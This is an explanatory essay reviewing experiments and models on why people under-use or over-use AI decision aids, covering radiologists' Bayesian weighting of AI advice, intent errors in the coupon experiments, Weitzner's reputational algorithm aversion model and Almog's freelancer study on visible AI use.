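To find out what had gone wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

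log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own judgement (*d*). In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much too little weight relative to their own judgement, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The same version also assumed that the radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Ignoring such overlap is a form of correlation neglect, which can also make a doctor count one laboratory test twice.

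Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI then makes a prediction that is ten times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, the probability should rise to 71%. With the estimated weights, it rises to only 35%. But if the AI's prediction reflects only what the radiologist had already seen in the image, the probability should stay at 20%, and 35% is too high. The same way of weighing evidence can therefore make a radiologist rely on the AI too little in one case and too much in another.

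Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and one's own can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality and the AI puts the chance at 30% for one of them. Taken alone, this is a reason for more suspicion. But a radiologist who had reached 60% from the same X-ray might have expected a much higher figure from the AI if the abnormality were there. In that case, the AI's 30% should make the radiologist less suspicious. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that ignoring the overlap would push the estimate the wrong way in 22.5% of assessments, and in those assessments the AI reduced accuracy.

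The data don't fit the alternative explanation that the radiologists were protecting themselves from liability. Someone worried about liability might raise a probability on the AI's advice but refuse to lower one, whereas the radiologists lowered their estimates on average when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. Lack of effort probably wasn't the main problem either, because Agarwal and colleagues offered some of them a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy, and this did not significantly change the AI's effects.

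Most of the radiologists did not have a low opinion of the AI, either. Before starting, they read about its performance and looked at 50 example cases with its output, and in a survey at the end only 16% thought it was inaccurate. They misjudged how much the AI added to what they already knew more than they misjudged how good it was. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked. Either way, as long as radiologists make these errors, most cases are better left to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

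### Knowing how accurate one is

If misjudging oneself is part of the problem, people with a realistic view of their own accuracy should benefit more from a machine's help. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, tested this with data from the same radiologists. He compared each radiologist's average confidence when working without the AI to their accuracy. Over 15 kinds of finding, average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained about half a percentage point more than others of similar accuracy, a difference roughly as large as the average gain. Caplin and colleagues had found the same relationship among online participants who judged whether people in photographs were over 21.

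The evidence from radiologists is fairly weak. The relationship was not statistically significant when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration, or when he looked at a subsample of 140 radiologists. His main measure also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it doesn't show that radiologists are generally overconfident.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, used the photograph task to study how people change their minds after AI advice. Each of their 377 participants looked at 160 faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then labeled each face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the estimate. About half the participants knew how accurate the AI was and how the researchers had trained it, while the rest knew nothing about it.

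By Bayes' rule, advice of a given strength should change an uncertain person's estimate more than a nearly certain person's. If the AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the participant's, "More likely Over 21" should raise a participant's estimate of the chance that someone is over 21 from 50% to 80%, but from 5% to only 17%. Participants instead changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they were almost sure of, and less when they had been uncertain. If they already put the chance at about 62% or higher, this advice made almost no difference on average.

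People who knew the AI's accuracy showed the same pattern. Still, a large change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who answered 5% after a quick glance may be right to reconsider when the AI disagrees.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) used hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. When the AI reported an embolism, the radiologists at first disagreed in 30% of cases, but by the second year they disagreed in only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was better than they had thought, or they may have grown less willing to argue with it or less careful about checking it. Agreement rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

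When radiologists had diagnosed an embolism and the AI had not, both found none in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Many of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, though treatment could have cleared some of the clots. Experience also didn't lead all radiologists to treat the AI's findings alike. Some rejected half of the embolisms it reported, while others accepted nearly all of them.

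If appraisal errors cause misuse and disuse, accurate feedback should correct both. Operators who learn how often they and the machine have each been right should switch to whichever does better, and those who combine the two should improve once they learn when the machine adds something new. Practice might also help. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had people use an aid heavily at first. Participants later performed better than they had unaided, though they chose to use the aid less than during training. But an operator who has seen both records, believes them and still picks the less accurate option is not making an appraisal error.

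## Knowing the better option and refusing it

In 2002, Beck and colleagues used the term "action error" for knowingly selecting "the alternative with the lowest expected outcome". Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce renamed it an "intent error" in their 2007 paper, *Automation Usage Decisions*. Cornelius (2015) still used the newer term in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, a thesis that Beck supervised, and defined it as knowingly choosing an option with a lower probability of success.

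A choice can be an error under one of these definitions but not the other. Consider an operator who overrides a more accurate aid because a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm. For Cornelius this is an intent error, because the operator has knowingly taken the option with the lower probability of success. But when the harms are unequal enough, that option has the better expected outcome, so choosing it isn't an error by the 2002 definition. The difference would matter in a hospital or a cockpit, but it doesn't in an experiment that pays the same for every correct answer.

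Neither definition specifies whose outcomes count. Beck and colleagues also write about the "utilities" of the automated and manual options, and in decision theory a person's utility covers everything that person cares about. On that reading, someone could make an intent error only through weakness of will, like a smoker who wants to quit and lights up anyway. The experiments measured only whether people chose the option likely to produce more correct answers. So to establish an intent error, an experimenter has to show that the person believed the machine would do better. Calling the refusal foolish also requires evidence that the person wanted correct answers more than whatever they gained by refusing.

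### The coupon experiment

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues first reported in 1999. Students looked at the same kind of slides as in the soldier-detection experiment, but gave their own answer and rated their confidence before they saw the aid's answer. After 200 slides, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the aid had made.

The experimenters then offered the students $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer on ten randomly chosen trials. Each student chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's, and then explained the choice in writing. Of the students who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% chose their own answers. Moes and colleagues found much the same in 1999, when 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

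Misuse had been more common when students saw the aid's answer first. Dzindolet and colleagues explain the reversal by automation bias, since people can't use the aid's answer as a shortcut if they have already given their own. That may be part of the explanation, but the students were also making a different kind of decision. In the first experiment they could accept the aid's answer on a difficult slide and ignore it on an easy one, whereas in the coupon experiment they had to rely on the aid for all ten trials or none. This makes disuse easier to identify, because a student who can't mix the two sets of answers will earn the most, on average, by choosing the more accurate set.

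In their written explanations, the students who kept their own answers gave several reasons. In one experiment, 23% of participants said they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. Others thought it would be wrong to be paid for the aid's work. One wrote that being paid for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me", and another that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do". Dzindolet and colleagues call this a moral obligation to rely on oneself.

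Some students had another person's answers as their aid instead of a computer's. Of these, 24 (44%) gave this moral reason, compared with 9 (17%) of those with a computer's answers. Perhaps taking credit for a person's work feels more like cheating than taking credit for a program's.

A separate group learned that their aid had made about as many errors as they had. In this group, 71% justified relying on themselves by saying that they wouldn't earn any more by relying on the aid. They were right, and their choice should not count as disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that these students preferred their own answers because using them gave an illusion of control, and cite the psychologist Ellen Langer's finding that people often behave illogically to get that illusion. But it is not illogical to choose the option you slightly prefer when both are about equally good.

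### Feedback and scenario training

Accurate feedback makes some people accept a better aid. In a 2000 follow-up study, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce reduced disuse by telling people about the aid's superior performance after each trial, at the end of the 200 trials, or both.

In a 2007 experiment by Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, participants completed 200 training trials of a target-detection task and then chose between relying on themselves and relying on a more accurate machine. With no intervention, 84% relied on themselves. Feedback reduced this to 55%, and feedback combined with scenario training aimed at intent errors reduced it to 29%.

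Feedback reduced disuse by 29 percentage points and scenario training reduced it by another 26, leaving 29. These figures may not show how much disuse came from appraisal errors, intent errors, and people whom neither method could reach, respectively.

The figures don't support such a neat division. Some of the people who received feedback may not have believed it, in which case they were still making appraisal errors, and the scenario training may have worked by making the feedback more convincing. Feedback can also fix an intent error. A participant might correctly guess that the machine is better, think the difference is small, and decide that doing the task personally is worth a few extra mistakes. If feedback then shows that the difference is large, this person may well switch. By definition they were making an intent error before the feedback, because they already knew which option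 was more likely to succeed, and the feedback changed only their estimate of how much better it was.

The experiment shows that more than half of the participants kept refusing a better machine after the researchers gave them the relevant numbers, and that something other than the numbers could roughly halve that group. Both results need explaining if operators reject automation only because they lack information about it.

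### The John Henry effect

In American folk songs, the railway worker John Henry races a steam drill with his hammer, wins, and dies from the effort. In *Effects of Human–Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task* (2009), Beck, McKinney, Dzindolet and Pierce used his name for their proposal that some operators refuse automation because they see it as a competitor. They expected operators to refuse it more often the more they had personally invested in doing the task without help.

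The researchers varied this investment by changing the alternative to the machine. One group chose between their own performance and the machine's, while the other chose between another person's performance and the machine's, so they had no record of their own to defend. The researchers told participants how many errors each option had made.

People choosing between themselves and the machine showed more disuse (rejecting the machine when it was the better option) and less misuse (picking it when it was the worse one) than people choosing between someone else and the machine. Personal involvement pushed people towards the human option whether or not it was better, so they got fewer answers right when the machine was better and more right when it was worse. If involvement had simply made people careless about the error counts, both kinds of mistake should have become more common.

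Overconfidence might explain some of the difference. People find many reasons to discount their own bad record, such as being tired or having only just learned the task, but they rarely make the same excuses for a stranger. A general dislike of machines can't explain the difference, because both groups were deciding whether to accept a machine.

The comparison also doesn't show that people were competing with the machine in particular. They may want their own answers to count whatever the alternative is, and testing that would require measuring how often they turn down a better human. The coupon experiments suggest that they often would, since the students who wrote about fairness were mostly those whose aid was another person. The experiment clearly shows that people favour their own work, but they might do so without the rivalry that the name "John Henry effect" implies.

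### Did they believe the machine was better?

In the experiment by Moes and colleagues, a student who understood the error counts could not reasonably have attributed the aid's lower count to chance. A student with 40 errors in 200 trials would have had an aid with 20. If the two were equally accurate and erred independently, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

But the students may not have believed the figures they were given. Some may have expected to improve with practice. Others may have suspected that the experimenters had made the figures up, which would have been reasonable in a psychology experiment, and the experimenters had in fact arranged the aid's accuracy. The 23% who said they trusted themselves more had apparently not accepted what the feedback implied. If the same proportion of the 81% felt this way, then about 19 in every 100 students told of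 a far better aid were making appraisal errors, and at most 62 might have been making intent errors. That second number would be lower still if some of the students who wrote about fairness also had doubts about the aid that they didn't mention.

Experiments on delegation need to account for people's beliefs about whether the AI will be correct. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people were substantially more likely to delegate a decision to an AI when they were more confident it would be correct. The relationship was strongest for grammar tasks and weakest for questions about images, where people already delegated a lot. Neither knowledge about AI nor a liking for effortful thinking reliably predicted delegation.

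Cornelius tested a more extreme case, in which the machine never made a mistake. Participants made simulated combat firing decisions, and some could get advice from the machine. Those with the machine made fewer errors overall. They were faster than people without it when they decided correctly, but slower when they decided wrongly. The slower wrong decisions suggest that participants were torn rather than careless. They could just as easily have been torn between the machine's answer and what they saw themselves as between a correct answer and their pride, and only the second would be an intent error.

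The simplest way to find out whether people knowingly refuse the better option is to ask them what they believe before they choose. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) did this in *The Control Premium*, with an experiment that involved no machines. Participants could bet on themselves to answer a quiz question correctly or on a partner to answer a different one. They first estimated each person's chance of success. Given those estimates, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they only wanted to maximise their expected money, but they did so in 64.9%.

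Since the 56.4% figure already uses people's own estimates, overconfidence can't explain the gap. Nor can random mistakes, because they would pull the share of people betting on themselves down towards 50%. Owens and colleagues conclude that people will pay to control their own payoff. A 2012 working-paper version, also called *The Control Premium*, instead compared participants with money-maximisers whose beliefs were accurate. Participants were 20% more likely than these money-maximisers to choose to control their own payoff. Overconfidence explained some of that excess, but 34% of it could only be explained by the wish for control.

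Both causes are real, and a choice alone doesn't show which one produced it. Owens and colleagues warn that researchers who infer people's beliefs from their choices may overestimate overconfidence. Researchers studying automation can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If they assume that everyone believed the feedback, they will overestimate intent errors.

### Did they want the most correct answers?

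Calling a choice an intent error also assumes that the operator should be judged by task success. In the coupon experiment, success had no value beyond the coupons. Finding a soldier in a photograph protected no one, and a student who turned down the better aid reduced only their own earnings. A student who got 80% of slides right and turned down an aid that got 90% right could expect to earn $4.00 in cafeteria coupons instead of $4.50.

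It is unclear whether people still refuse the better option when more is at stake. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that larger rewards or penalties for correct decisions would have reduced disuse in their experiments. But elsewhere in the same report they say that valuable rewards and severe penalties make people work harder at the task themselves, which sometimes leads to disuse, and that in combat disuse may therefore be more of a problem than misuse. Both predictions could be right about different people, because higher stakes give those who know the machine is better more reason to accept it and those who trust their own effort more reason to try harder.

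Cornelius offered participants zero, three or six credit points for correct decisions and found that the size of the reward had no significant effect on anything she measured. This is only weak evidence that incentives don't matter, because a few credit points may have been too small a reward to change anyone's mind, and one non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest effect.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with AI negotiators, shows how easily an observer can confuse a participant's goal with the researchers' measure of success. In the experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The chips had a different private value for each player, and each tried to finish with chips worth more than those they started with. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from an AI that was better at the game than people are.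 An "advisor" suggested moves that the player could accept or ignore, a "coach" commented on moves the player had drafted, and a "delegate" made the moves itself. On every turn, players could use the AI or act on their own.

Among participants, 44% liked the AI advisor best and only 19% preferred the AI delegate, but only the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own in all three games, but players with an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored the AI's proposals.

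This may not be a case of people refusing the better option, because the researchers measured total gains, while each player was trying to increase their own. Much of the benefit from delegating went to other people. By making better offers, delegates raised the gains of players who weren't using them by 21.6%, while Zhu and colleagues describe the gains to the person who delegated as only "suggestive". Someone who preferred the advisor might have given up very little of their own money to stay in charge. They may also not have known that the delegate did better, since people can prefer one kind of help without having a view about which earns more.

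### Is it a mistake to want to earn one's own reward?

Some students in the coupon experiment probably believed that the aid would earn them more but turned it down because they wanted to be paid for their own work. Their refusal fits the definition of an intent error exactly, but it is much less clear that they did anything wrong.

People often choose to do things themselves that someone or something else could do better. A person who enjoys crosswords doesn't look up the answers, and a marathon runner doesn't take the bus. We don't call these people irrational, because they care how they finish the crossword or the race. A student who thinks a reward should reflect how well they did has a similar reason for ignoring the aid, and can reasonably call that reason fairness.

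The average participant in the quiz experiment would give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control. Losing 50 cents out of $4.50 is an 11% loss, within that range. A student who was right 70% of the time and refused an aid that was right 95% of the time would lose $1.25 out of $4.75, or 26%, which would be harder to explain by an ordinary wish for control. These comparisons are rough because the quiz participants were giving up a bet on another person. People may pay less to avoid depending on a machine, given how much less often the students with a computer aid mentioned fairness.

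Another explanation is that people want to be able to say they had a hand in the result. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that this preference may lie behind several findings, including Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's finding that people are unwilling to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can slightly affect the result. Being allowed to adjust the forecast slightly should hardly matter to people who care only about accuracy and know that the algorithm is more accurate, but it would matter a great deal to people who want the forecast to be partly theirs. It would also matter to people who wrongly believed that their adjustments were improvements, so interpreting this finding also requires measuring what people believed.

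Keeping control is sometimes a mistake. It is a mistake when people think that being in control makes them more likely to win, which is what an illusion of control usually means. That is a false belief about the odds and therefore an appraisal error, even if the person experiences it as a preference. Keeping control is also a mistake when people would change their minds after seeing what they gave up. A student who regrets turning down the aid on learning that it would have earned two dollars more has some reason to call the decision a mistake, while one who is still glad to have earned the money without help does not.

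The preference is hardest to defend when someone else bears the loss. A radiologist who knows that an AI reads a certain kind of scan more accurately, but overrides it for the satisfaction of making the diagnosis, is putting the patient's health at risk. The radiologist may be acting rationally, as may one who overrides the AI to protect a reputation, but the patient never agreed to the risk. The students in the coupon experiment were risking their own lunch money, so their behaviour shows that people will knowingly turn down a better machine when the loss is small and falls on themselves. It is much weaker evidence of how many would do so when a patient could be harmed.

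## Rejecting the machine to look skilled or keep a position

Operators' answers affect their reputation as well as the task's outcome. A manager who notices that an operator always agrees with the machine may conclude that the machine could do the job alone. An operator who wants to keep the job therefore has a reason to disagree now and then, even when the machine is probably right. Operators can want to look useful without feeling the rivalry with the machine that the name "John Henry effect" implies.

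### How much credit an override has to earn

When the 80%-accurate operator and the 90%-accurate aid err independently, the aid is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements and the operator in 8. Suppose a superior gives one unit of credit for a correct answer that agrees with the aid, *c* units for a correct answer that contradicts it, and nothing for a wrong answer. Over those 26 cases, always following the aid earns 18 units and always overriding it earns 8*c*. Overriding earns more when *c* is greater than 18/8, or 2.25.

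If *c* is 3, an operator who always overrides earns 24 units of credit instead of 18, while the organisation gets 8 correct answers instead of 18. The operator may know all of these figures. Feedback on the aid's accuracy can correct an appraisal error, but it would not change this operator's decision to override.

The threshold is higher when the operator and the aid tend to make the same mistakes. If they are both wrong in the same 8% of cases, the aid is right six times as often as the operator when they disagree, so *c* has to exceed 6. Blame for wrong overrides also raises the threshold. If the operator lost one unit of credit for each wrong override, *c* would have to exceed 4.5 in the original example.

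A superior who gives an operator three times as much credit for being right when the machine is wrong may have good reason to. Anyone can agree with a machine that is nearly always right, so being right along with it is poor evidence of skill.

### Weitzner's model

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, shows that a manager who reasons perfectly well can still reward workers for overriding an algorithm. In the model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur, such as whether a firm's cash flow will rise or fall. The worker is equally likely to have high or low skill, and only the worker knows which. The worker has a private hunch (a "signal", in the paper's terms), which is right with probability *H* for a high-skill worker and *L* for a low-skill one. The worker and the manager both see an algorithm's prediction, which is right with probability *A*,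 between *L* and *H*.

The worker submits a forecast, and then the outcome becomes known. The manager compares the forecast with the algorithm's prediction and the outcome, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the worker has high skill. The worker cares only about maximizing this estimate, because future pay depends on it.

In Weitzner's worked example, the low-skill worker is right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and the high-skill worker 62%. Without the algorithm, if both types of worker report their hunches honestly, a correct forecast raises the manager's estimate of the chance that the worker is high-skill from 50% to 53%, and a wrong one lowers it to 46%. Either type therefore does best by giving the answer that is more likely to be right, which is also what the manager wants.

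Once the algorithm is available, the manager wants low-skill workers to copy it and high-skill workers to report their own hunches. When a worker's hunch and the algorithm disagree, a low-skill worker's hunch is right 45% of the time and a high-skill worker's is right 52% of the time. If everyone did what the manager wants, forecasts would be right 61% of the time on average.

This efficient arrangement would not last. If the manager expected only high-skill workers to contradict the algorithm, the manager would take any override as proof of high skill, whether or not the forecast came true. A low-skill worker who followed the algorithm would leave the manager estimating a 38% chance that the worker was high-skill if the algorithm was right, and 28% if it was wrong. Contradicting the algorithm would raise that estimate to 100%. Low-skill workers would therefore start to override, and the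 manager's expectation would no longer be correct. Efficient use is therefore not what economists call an equilibrium, in which everyone does as well as they can given what the others do and the manager's beliefs are accurate.

In equilibrium, low-skill workers follow the algorithm in a fraction γ of disagreements and override it in the rest, where γ makes following and overriding equally good for their reputation. If they always reported their own hunches, an override would earn no more credit than agreement, and they would do better by copying the more accurate algorithm.

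The table gives the manager's estimate for each possible result after the worker's hunch and the algorithm disagree or the worker follows the algorithm. The last two columns apply the formulas to Weitzner's example and to the 80% operator with a 90% aid, assuming high-skill colleagues are right 95% of the time.

| Result | Estimated chance of high skill | *L* = .55, *A* = .60, *H* = .62 | *L* = .80, *A* = .90, *H* = .95 |
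|---|---|---|---|
| Overrode and was right | *H* / (*H* + (1 − γ)*L*) | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| Overrode and was wrong | (1 − *H*) / ((1 − *H*) + (1 − γ)(1 − *L*)) | 46.2% | 27.7% |
| Followed and was right | *H* / (*H* + *L* + γ(1 − *L*)) | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Followed and was wrong | (1 − *H*) / ((1 − *H*) + (1 − *L*) + γ*L*) | 45.3% | 9.5% |

The formula in the top row, for instance, covers cases where the algorithm is wrong. A high-skill worker has the right hunch with probability *H* and always acts on it, while a low-skill worker has it with probability *L* and acts on it with probability only 1 − γ.

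In Weitzner's example, low-skill workers follow the algorithm in only about 1.5% of disagreements (γ = 0.0148), even though following it would raise their chance of being right from 45% to 55%. Being right instead of wrong raises the manager's estimate of their skill by only about 7 percentage points, so the extra accuracy would raise it by about 0.7 of a point on average. The act of overriding the algorithm raises the estimate by about the same amount.

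The resulting forecasts are right 58.5% of the time on average. The algorithm alone would be right 60% of the time, and using it efficiently would raise this to 61%. Workers without the algorithm would also be right 58.5% of the time, so it adds only about four correct forecasts in every 10,000.

Workers who use an algorithm can be less accurate than the algorithm alone only if their own average accuracy is lower than the algorithm's, as it is here (58.5% against 60%). If their average is higher, they are always more accurate than the algorithm, though still less accurate than they would be if they used it efficiently.

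Weitzner's three accuracies are close together, so overriding the aid loses little accuracy. If the operator is instead right 80% of the time, the aid 90% and the colleague 95%, γ rises to about 0.35. The operator still overrides the aid in 65% of disagreements, although the aid is right in 69% of them. Forecasts are right 89.2% of the time on average, compared with 90% for the aid alone and 92.5% under efficient use. The firm gets about a third of the improvement the aid could have provided.

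In this second example, the manager is only 1.24 times as confident in a worker who correctly overrode the aid as in one who correctly followed it. That is well below the simple threshold of 2.25, but the worker still gains by overriding because the manager judges a failed override less harshly than a mistake made by following the aid. A high-skill worker would usually have noticed that the aid was wrong, so following it looks bad. The simple threshold doesn't account for this because it gives no credit for any wrong answer.

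Operators override an aid more often when it is less accurate. If the aid in the second example were right 85% of the time instead of 90%, the operator would follow it in only about 14% of disagreements. The aid would still be more accurate than the operator, so the manager would want the operator to follow it every time.

By the manager's standard, all these overrides by low-skill workers are disuse. They also fit Cornelius's definition of an intent error, since the workers know that the algorithm is more likely to be right. But nobody in the model reasons badly, and even the manager isn't misled, because the manager's estimates already allow for how often low-skill workers override.

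### How far the model applies

Weitzner assumes that high-skill workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and points out that a firm whose algorithm was more accurate than every worker would not need the workers' information. Workers might still override such an algorithm if their pay depended on looking skilled, because overriding it and being right would be better evidence of skill than copying it. Weitzner's equations also have a solution for this case, in which even high-skill workers override the more accurate algorithm.

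The assumption that workers know their own skill is more doubtful. Most models of this kind assume they don't, and the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied were often wrong about how much weight to give their own judgement. A low-skill worker who believes he is highly skilled will override the algorithm in good faith, and a manager will see the same behaviour as if he were overriding it to look skilled.

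Workers in the model also care only about their reputation. A treasurer who owns shares in the firm, or a doctor who cares about the patient, would follow a better algorithm more often. Weitzner adds that for the model to apply, decisions should be important and fairly infrequent, because a manager who sees hundreds of forecasts will soon learn who is skilled without having to interpret overrides. The model therefore suits investment decisions better than routine work.

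One possible remedy is to show the algorithm's prediction only to the worker. The manager could then judge workers only by whether their forecasts came true, and both types would give the answer that was more likely to be right. In Weitzner's example this would restore the efficient 61%, but the manager would learn very little about who was skilled. A correct forecast would raise the estimated chance that a worker was skilled to only 50.8%, and a wrong one would lower it to only 48.7%. A firm that has to decide whom to promote may accept worse forecasts to get better information about its staff.

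Keeping the prediction private may also be impractical. The people who build the algorithm need to see its output to improve it, and a firm that has promised workers privacy will be tempted to look at it later.

Hiding the algorithm's prediction until the worker has made a forecast doesn't help much. Both types of worker would report their hunches, and the manager, unable to tell the types apart, would either always follow the workers or always follow the algorithm. In Weitzner's example the manager always follows the algorithm, which leaves the workers with nothing to do.

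A fixed long-term wage would remove workers' reason to impress anyone. But high-skill workers could leave for better offers, and the firm might attract mainly low-skill applicants. Weitzner also notes that workers on a fixed wage would have no reason to prefer either answer, so the firm might need to give them some equity as well.

Workers in the model would have the same reason to contradict a consultant's forecast if their manager had also read it. Their apparent algorithm aversion is a reluctance to agree with any forecast their manager can see, whether or not it comes from a machine.

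The model shows that concern for reputation could cause disuse, but not how often it does. Weitzner says the model fits the radiologists' results, although the radiologists were in an experiment and had no manager to impress. He also cites judges who do worse than an algorithm when they override it, but judges may have other goals.

### A field experiment with freelancers

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) directly tested whether people use an AI less when someone who can rehire them is watching. In July 2025 he hired 450 US freelancers with experience of similar jobs through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. One later withdrew their data. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After each choice, the worker saw an AI's recommendation. If it was different, the worker could only keep the original answer or switch to the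 AI's.

The instructions truthfully said that the AI was right 85% of the time and warned that it might miss some images that people find easy. The job paid $10. Almog told the workers that 30% of them could repeat it for $20, and that an HR specialist would help choose which ones by reviewing anonymous profiles.

Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups. The control group knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The second group knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The third group knew this too, and got a message saying the specialist had been assured that all the candidates had strong records on Upwork. Workers in every group knew that the specialist had been told to judge who would be most accurate in another session of the same task, with the same kind of AI help.

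Control workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of all images, compared with 26.2% for workers whose switches were visible to the specialist. When workers disagreed with the AI, that visibility lowered the switching rate from 64% to 56%. It also lowered final accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%.

Workers whose switches were visible did not make up for switching less with better first answers or better choices about when to switch. They spent about two seconds longer than the usual 21 on their first answer, but it was no more accurate, and they did not become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog simulated what would have happened if control workers had randomly rejected 14% of the recommendations they accepted. Their average gain from the AI would have fallen from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 gained by workers whose switches were visible. Visibility had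 a similar effect on men and women, on workers with more and less experience, and from the beginning of the job to the end.

Being watched explains only part of the disuse in this experiment. Workers could have been right about 85% of the time by accepting every recommendation. The control group fell 5.9 percentage points short of that, and being watched widened the gap by another 2.7 points, a little under a third of the total. The rest presumably comes from causes that don't depend on being watched, such as overconfidence.

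The control group also provides a rough test of Weitzner's remedy, since the evaluator could not compare those workers with the AI. Hiding the comparison improved accuracy. But the experiment differs from the model, in which low-skill workers imitate colleagues who can beat the AI overall. In the experiment, no worker was more accurate overall than the AI without its help, although many could beat it on particular images.

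In a later version of *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) argues that fear of losing work to the AI is a less likely explanation, because the share of workers who would return was fixed at 30%, so relying on the AI could not reduce the amount of future work. It is harder to rule out that the instructions gave workers a hint, since people who learn that an evaluator will see a particular number may reasonably assume that it counts, even if the stated criterion is accuracy. This doesn't make the result less relevant to real workplaces, because employers who track AI use give their staff the same hint.

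Reassuring the specialist made no difference. Workers who received the extra message switched 4.6 percentage points less often than the control group, and those who did not receive it switched 4.0 points less often. Almog had expected the message to help, but many workers said afterwards that it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they then tried to meet by using the AI less. The message concerned only the workers' past record. A message that the specialist would be happy to see them accept the AI's advice might have worked better.

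Almog let workers choose a sentence praising their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement for their public feedback on Upwork, to find out what they thought heavy AI use would suggest about them. In the control group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of workers who learned that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups. The instructions had told the second group that heavy reliance might worry future employers, so some of the difference may reflect that warning.

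### Was the fear justified?

Almog invited some of the workers back and asked 93 of them, all from the groups whose switches had been visible, to do the evaluator's job. Each scored 20 real profiles of other returning workers on a scale from 0 to 100. A higher score made a worker more likely to be selected, and part of the evaluator's pay depended on how accurate the selected worker was in the second session, so the evaluators had a reason to judge carefully.

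Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and each extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36 points. Evaluators therefore penalised three additional switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. AI use had a statistically significant effect on the scores of 70 evaluators, 69 of whom penalised it.

So workers who expected a penalty were right about how people like themselves would judge them. But they may have been wrong about the real HR specialist, whose opinion was the one that mattered. Almog does not report how the specialist weighed AI use.

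The workers seem to have overreacted, even if the specialist judged as harshly as they did. Switching on 4.3% fewer images would have spared them a penalty of about 1.5 points, but their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, which would have lost them about 2.7 points. Switching less would have helped them only if the specialist had considered about 1.6 extra switches as bad as a wrong answer. Both effects are uncertain estimates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some workers made an appraisal error about the evaluator instead of the AI.

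A worker could respond to the penalty more sensibly by giving up only the least valuable switches. In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy switches whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the AI's accuracy. A penalty for switching lowers that cutoff. With an AI that is right 85% of the time and a penalty of 0.36, the cutoff falls from 85% to 49%. The workers' choices looked more like rejecting recommendations at random.

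It is less clear whether the evaluators were right to penalise AI use. A worker who rarely switches may be stubborn, or may be so good at the task that the AI usually agrees. The profiles showed switches as a share of all images, so evaluators couldn't tell these two cases apart from the switch rate alone. Accuracy on 50 images is also a noisy measure of ability, so an evaluator could reasonably look for other clues. Penalising AI use would have been a good way to predict performance if, among workers with the same accuracy in the first session, those who had switched less did better in the second. Almog doesn't report whether they did.

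### How observers judge people who use AI

Evidence that people think less of those who rely on machines predates generative AI. In a 2013 study cited by Weitzner, Victoria Shaffer and colleagues found that patients rated doctors who used computerised recommendations lower than doctors who did not.

Fellow clinicians can be just as critical. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes. On a seven-point scale, they rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 on average when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to check a decision, and 3.79 when it was the main tool for making the decision. Ratings of overall competence followed the same pattern.

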